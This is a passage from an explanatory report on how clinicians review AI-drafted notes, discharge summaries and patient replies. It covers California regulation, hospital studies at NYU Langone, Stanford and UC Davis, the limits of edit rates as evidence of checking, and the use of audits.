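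This gives clinicians a reason to check, but doesn't make checking easier. Goddard found mixed results from holding people accountable. Bala recommends that practices set aside time for review and that physicians check medications and diagnoses first. Checking in that order is better for catching hallucinations than omissions.

### Keeping the clinician's judgement independent

Another California law, Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, health facilities and physicians' offices will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians retain independent professional judgement when AI decision support informs care. The law covers AI that produces a recommendation, analysis or similar output to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment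 or the timing of care. A draft that proposes follow-up tests seems to qualify, but a plain record of the conversation might not.

According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), an earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the AI's output, and it counted documentation that needs professional expertise as a clinical decision. The bill's author cited the 2023 experiment with deliberately biased AI models, described earlier, and said that a human in the loop was "not a panacea". The final law still relies on the clinician, because it protects the clinician's judgement without requiring evidence that the clinician catches errors.

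A second bill would have required health facilities to tell staff about each AI tool's intended use, known risks and limitations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). It would also have barred employers from punishing staff for overriding a tool or for following it. Physicians' and hospitals' associations opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He objected that it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

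The vetoed bill would also have stopped companies and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override the AI released them from liability. Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message didn't discuss this provision. Without it, a company whose tool produces a made-up diagnosis can still try to blame the clinician who missed the error.

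## What records from hospitals show

The laws described above leave the last check to the clinician. Hospital records give some idea of what clinicians do with AI drafts. A hospital can compare each draft with the signed text, and its software logs how long staff spend on a task. But most studies report how often clinicians used or changed drafts, not how many errors they caught.

### Two studies of hospital summaries

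The most thorough search for leftover errors took place in a timed simulation rather than in live care. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, used 100 past admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. The patient's own clinicians had already written a hospital course summary for each admission, and a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a second one. Ten residents edited both without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to edit each summary to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of made-up or wrong statements.

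On average, the residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written them. They judged that the clinicians' version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and that the AI version had fewer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. They also rated the AI versions more complete.

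The summaries that residents had edited less therefore still had more errors. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. That claim is slightly too strong, because the attendings never rated the summaries before editing. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, in which case the residents could have corrected the same share of errors in both versions. The tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often muddled the order of events, and the attendings attributed many of the errors to this and to awkward wording. They described the difference between the two versions as slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons, and the study didn't assess whether any of the errors could harm a patient.

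Deference to a machine is also an incomplete explanation, since the residents didn't know which summaries were AI-written (unless they recognized the style). Fluent wording could still have made them less careful. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may have been too little to detect subtle errors. The short time would have affected review of both versions, but it would have mattered more for the version with more errors.

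The other study, on a working hospital unit, found little cause for concern. From August to October 2025, François Grolleau's team at Stanford had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, draft summaries every night for the 24-bed unit. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could ignore them. They used AI text in the final summary for 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

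The physicians gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, and they thought that 88 had no potential for harm even if left unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), that draft said the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was given preventively for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

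The two results look contradictory mainly because different people looked for errors at different times:

| | NYU Langone | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Timed simulation with past admissions | Working hospital unit |
| Who edited the draft | Residents unfamiliar with the patient | The physician discharging the patient |
| Who looked for errors | Other physicians, who didn't know the author | The physician who received the draft |
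| Text they judged | The edited summary | The unedited draft |
| Question they answered | Which version has fewer false statements? | What is wrong, and could it do harm? |

NYU Langone counted an error only if it survived editing and somebody else then found it, while Stanford counted one only if the physician responsible for checking the draft noticed it. If that physician missed a false statement, it could enter the final summary uncounted. The Stanford pilot therefore shows that physicians saw few dangerous errors in the drafts, but not what share of the errors they caught. TechTarget quotes the Stanford paper as finding that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but the count included only omissions that physicians had identified.

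Physicians also gave feedback selectively, commenting on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they discarded the worst drafts without commenting, the reported error rates are too low. They rated none of these 100 drafts as likely to cause severe harm, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%.

But some of the difference is probably real. The Stanford tool used a newer model, checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The physicians reviewing the drafts were also treating the patients. Many of the omissions concerned events after the overnight draft, and a physician who had been on the unit that day would easily notice that these were missing.

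April Liang, one of the Stanford physicians, said that the drafts helped her most with complex patients whom she met shortly before they went home after a long stay. These seem to be the cases where she was least able to check the drafts from memory. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but which the patient's primary care team needed to know about. If the draft had left it out, a physician new to the patient would have been unlikely to notice.

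A stronger study would combine the two designs by having independent physicians check the final summaries from a working unit against the chart. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, NYU Langone has since added links from each fact in a summary to the original note, and plans to give the tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them.

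### Three figures about visit notes

In a commentary for the magazine Medical Economics, Bala cites three figures on visit notes from one pilot at the University of California, Davis: 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they signed nearly 15% of notes without an edit. Bala argues that a tool that is right so often tempts physicians to stop checking, and that the editing figures are evidence of this.

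All three figures are in the paper by Taylor and colleagues, but they describe different sets of notes. The 94.7% comes from physicians' own ratings of 356 drafts, and it describes the AI's drafts before correction, not the signed notes. The other two figures come from the vendor's software, which supplied editing data for only 960 notes because of technical problems. Physicians left 143 of those unedited.

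The dangerous case is a note with a serious error that nobody edits, and the three figures don't show how often this happened. Serious errors appeared in 5.3% of drafts. If physicians left 14.9% of those drafts unedited, the same share as for drafts overall, about 0.8% of all notes, or about 60 of the pilot's 7,545, would have had a serious error and no edits. If physicians edited every draft with a serious error, there would have been none. Taylor's team was still working on how the vendor's figures relate to physicians' ratings.

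Physicians also reported the errors that Bala uses as warnings, including a false diagnosis of diabetes. These errors show that a draft can contain a dangerous statement, but not that a physician overlooked it.

The paper contains some evidence against Bala's reading. Physicians gave 68% of the rated drafts a perfect score, meaning they saw no error with any risk of harm. If the two sets of notes were similar, about two-thirds of drafts would have needed no safety correction, yet physicians left only 15% unedited. They evidently made many edits for other reasons, though some of those edits may still have been necessary. The comparison is imperfect because physicians may have missed errors when rating the drafts.

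### Replies to patients

Staff don't use most of the replies that AI drafts to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff could start with the AI draft, write from scratch or use their usual reply screen. They chose the draft 19.4% of the time, and better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20% over the study.

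The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports more than 55,000 messages in total, so over 40,000 drafts were for messages that nobody answered. If the 19.4% is a share of answered messages, as seems likely, staff used only about 39 of every 1,000 drafts.

The time staff spend looking at drafts they don't use could easily cancel the time that drafts save. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch. At 24 seconds each, the 39 drafts used out of 1,000 would save about 16 minutes, and glancing at the other 961 for one second each would take just as long. The true saving per draft may be less than 24 seconds, since staff may have used drafts for the easier messages.

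The New York results suggest that a system should not draft a reply to every message. If 96% of previews are of no use, staff have good reason to stop reading them, much as they learn to dismiss false alarms. The researchers suggest writing drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help. Such a system could still choose the wrong messages, but staff would not have to look at tens of thousands of drafts for messages they were never going to answer.

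Message drafts and AI scribe notes also differ in what happens if the clinician does nothing. In New York, the AI's text entered a reply only if someone chose to start with it. A visit note from an AI scribe is already full of AI text when the clinician opens it, and that text stays unless the clinician removes it. The extra click for messages is a small safeguard, although staff can choose a draft without checking it. Staff in New York preferred short, informative drafts, and support staff liked a warmer tone, so many of their choices may have had little to do with accuracy.

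Other health systems have had similar results. In an early pilot at Stanford, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used 20% of drafts on average after five weeks. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use.

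*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, estimates how much editing AI drafts would need, but no clinician in it edited one. The conversations came from a rural health system that was not yet using AI to answer patients. The researchers used 144,000 of them to train models. For the tests, they had AI models draft replies to 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic, and compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written without AI. A language model counted what a clinician would have to add to and delete from each draft to turn it into the clinician's reply.

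The researchers combined the two counts into a score:

edit-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains. The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation is generous. For the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, *P* was 0.20 and *R* was 0.43. If a clinician wanted to send ten sentences, the draft would have about 21 sentences, including about four of those ten, so the clinician would have to write six and delete 17. Deleting is faster than writing, but the clinician has to read all 21 sentences to know which to delete. The study didn't time anyone. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts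 than writing replies, but lists measuring editing time as future work.

The study is more useful as evidence that clinicians disagree with each other. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly worse than the best models' drafts. A competent colleague's reply would therefore need about as much editing as the AI's. Much of the editing in a hospital may reflect differences in judgement and style rather than errors in the draft.

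It also shows how an edited reply can remain unsafe. Clinicians asked about the patient's symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models with only basic instructions did so in 2%. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who only shortened the diet advice before sending the AI's reply would have edited the draft but still left out the question about pregnancy, its most important omission.

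### Whether edits show vigilance

A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it, and the lack of edits alone doesn't show which. Bala treats a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. *KnowBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for clinical AI, instead counts all text the clinician keeps as work the system has completed, so a tool would get a perfect score if a physician signed everything unread.

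A physician with a higher edit rate can have a lower catch rate. Suppose two physicians each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. The first edits 15 drafts and corrects nine of the errors. The second edits 85, mostly to change the wording, and corrects two. The second physician's 85% edit rate makes them look far more diligent, but their catch rate is 20%, compared with 90% for the first.

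The numbers are invented, but the Davis pilot had a similar result. Ear, nose and throat surgeons changed far more of their notes than family physicians did (a median of 34.4% compared with 8.3%), yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. The pilot included only three of these surgeons, and their editing figure covers just 21 notes, so the contrast may not hold elsewhere. But it does show that physicians can edit drafts heavily even when they report no dangerous errors. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and differences in the drafts don't easily explain so wide a range.

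In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited drafts to correct errors, restore missing details, fit the norms of their specialty, and withstand scrutiny over billing and legal liability. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and concluded that clinicians mainly shortened and reorganized them. It also found a small group who edited very little and another who edited intensively, and suggested that workload, familiarity with the system and personal preference may explain the differences.

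The way an edit rate is calculated can also make it misleading. The vendor in the Davis pilot divided the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. If a physician adds 100 words to a 400-word draft to record physical examination findings the scribe could not have heard, the note counts as 20% edited, even though the AI's text is unchanged. Correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a 500-word note could prevent a tenfold overdose, but it counts as a 0.2% edit.

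Small and colleagues calculated the edit rate by dividing the number of changed characters by the length of the summary before or after editing, whichever was longer. The same number of changes therefore gives a longer summary a lower rate, and the AI summaries averaged 282 words, compared with 226 for the clinicians'. Residents deleted about as much text from each kind, and the total number of changed characters didn't differ significantly. They added far less to the AI summaries (197 characters, compared with 359), probably because those were more complete to begin with. The lower edit rate therefore seems to reflect length and completeness more than accuracy, and the attendings' ratings confirm that it was a poor indicator of false statements.

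The researchers also measured how much editing changed the meaning of each summary, using a language model that places texts on similar subjects close together. This measure is an improvement because it ignores trivial rewording. But like the similarity scores behind some source links, it can rate contradictory statements as close, so it could miss the most important correction in the document.

A hospital needs other records to tell whether a physician read a draft and found it correct or didn't read it. The simplest is how long the text was open. At 250 words a minute, reading an average AI summary from the NYU study would take just over a minute, so a physician who signed it after ten seconds can't have read it all. A long time is weaker evidence, since the physician may have been answering the phone. Time logs can also miss reading that happens elsewhere. The Stanford drafts arrived by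 email, so a log of time spent in the discharge summary might have missed time spent reading them.

Even when a log records reading time, it doesn't show how well someone checked the draft. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at the University of California, San Diego, those with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. They may have been checking the drafts carefully, or they may have just had more text to read.

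Records showing that the clinician opened the chart, the transcript or a source link are better evidence of checking, particularly if the clinician did so after the draft appeared. Someone who signs a summary of a long stay without opening a single note has either relied on memory or trusted the draft. Memory isn't a plausible explanation if the physician first met the patient that morning. But a physician who wrote most of the notes may not need to reopen them, so hospitals should not count every unopened chart as a failure. An opened chart also doesn't show which statements the physician checked, and someone who looked up the medications could still have missed a false diagnosis.

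Only a later audit can show whether the signed text was right. The auditor would compare the draft, the signed version and the source, and count the errors that the clinician removed, left in or added. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition, a much older kind of draft, from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces an obviously wrong word, which is easier to notice than a false statement in a fluent AI summary.

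An audit needn't cover every note. If physicians in the Davis pilot had left notes unedited at random, seven or eight of the 143 unedited notes would be expected to contain serious errors. Checking all 143 and finding none would have been strong evidence that physicians were choosing the right drafts to leave alone. Checking a sample of edited notes would be just as important, because a physician can rewrite a draft's prose and still miss a wrong dose.

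The result of an audit depends heavily on the auditor's standard. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit in which AI models reviewed 565 notes written by three commercial scribes. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing model raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. A hospital that changed its audit instructions between January and June could easily mistake the effect for a change in its physicians' behavior. It would need to keep the instructions the same, and preferably have clinicians check some of the verdicts.

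Studies of AI-written reports rarely combine these records. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, found that studies measured errors and editing with incompatible denominators and didn't consistently pair experts' acceptance of a report with a check of the same report's safety. A hospital needs that pairing to tell whether its physicians are accepting drafts because the drafts are good.

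Edit rates can still help hospitals decide which notes to audit. Taylor and colleagues propose watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all. A physician whose edit rate falls from 20% to 2% in a month with no software change deserves a closer look. If the vendor has just installed a better model, the same fall might reflect better drafts. Auditing a few dozen of that physician's notes would help show whether the physician was missing errors, at least if serious errors were as common as in the Davis drafts.

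### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians generally speak well of AI drafts. At a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both reviewers of a pair trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. They rejected nine AI summaries outright. Because the ratings were blind, these figures measure trust in the text, not attitudes to AI.

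People can also rate summaries well while reporting serious errors in them. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 clinicians and other staff at a London hospital for their opinions on summaries of data that patients had entered in an app. The paper reports no negative ratings on any criterion, although participants' comments mentioned dosing errors and outdated data. It also gives summaries with dosing complaints an overall quality score of 2 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of negative ratings. The researchers, who all worked for the app's maker, Careology, attribute the dosing complaints to medication data that the model had not received. That explains the error, but a clinician relying on the summary would still have lacked the right dose.

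The records show clinicians using AI drafts more sparingly, at least for messages. Clinicians in the early Stanford pilot said the drafts met or exceeded their expectations, but they used only one in five, and their reading and writing times didn't change. These findings can both be true, because a clinician can value the occasional good draft and ignore the rest, and may ignore even a sound draft if the message needs no answer. Stanford's physicians used AI text more than half the time for hospital summaries, which someone has to write anyway.

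Physicians' opinions differ most clearly from the records on how much time drafts save. In the Stanford summary pilot, more than 65% of physicians said the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third said they saved over 15 minutes per summary. The logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, which could have been due to chance. The researchers think that revising a draft felt like less work than writing one, and the physicians' burnout scores did fall. But if physicians can misjudge the time a task takes by ten minutes, they may also misjudge how carefully they checked the draft, so a hospital can't rely on asking them how well they review drafts.
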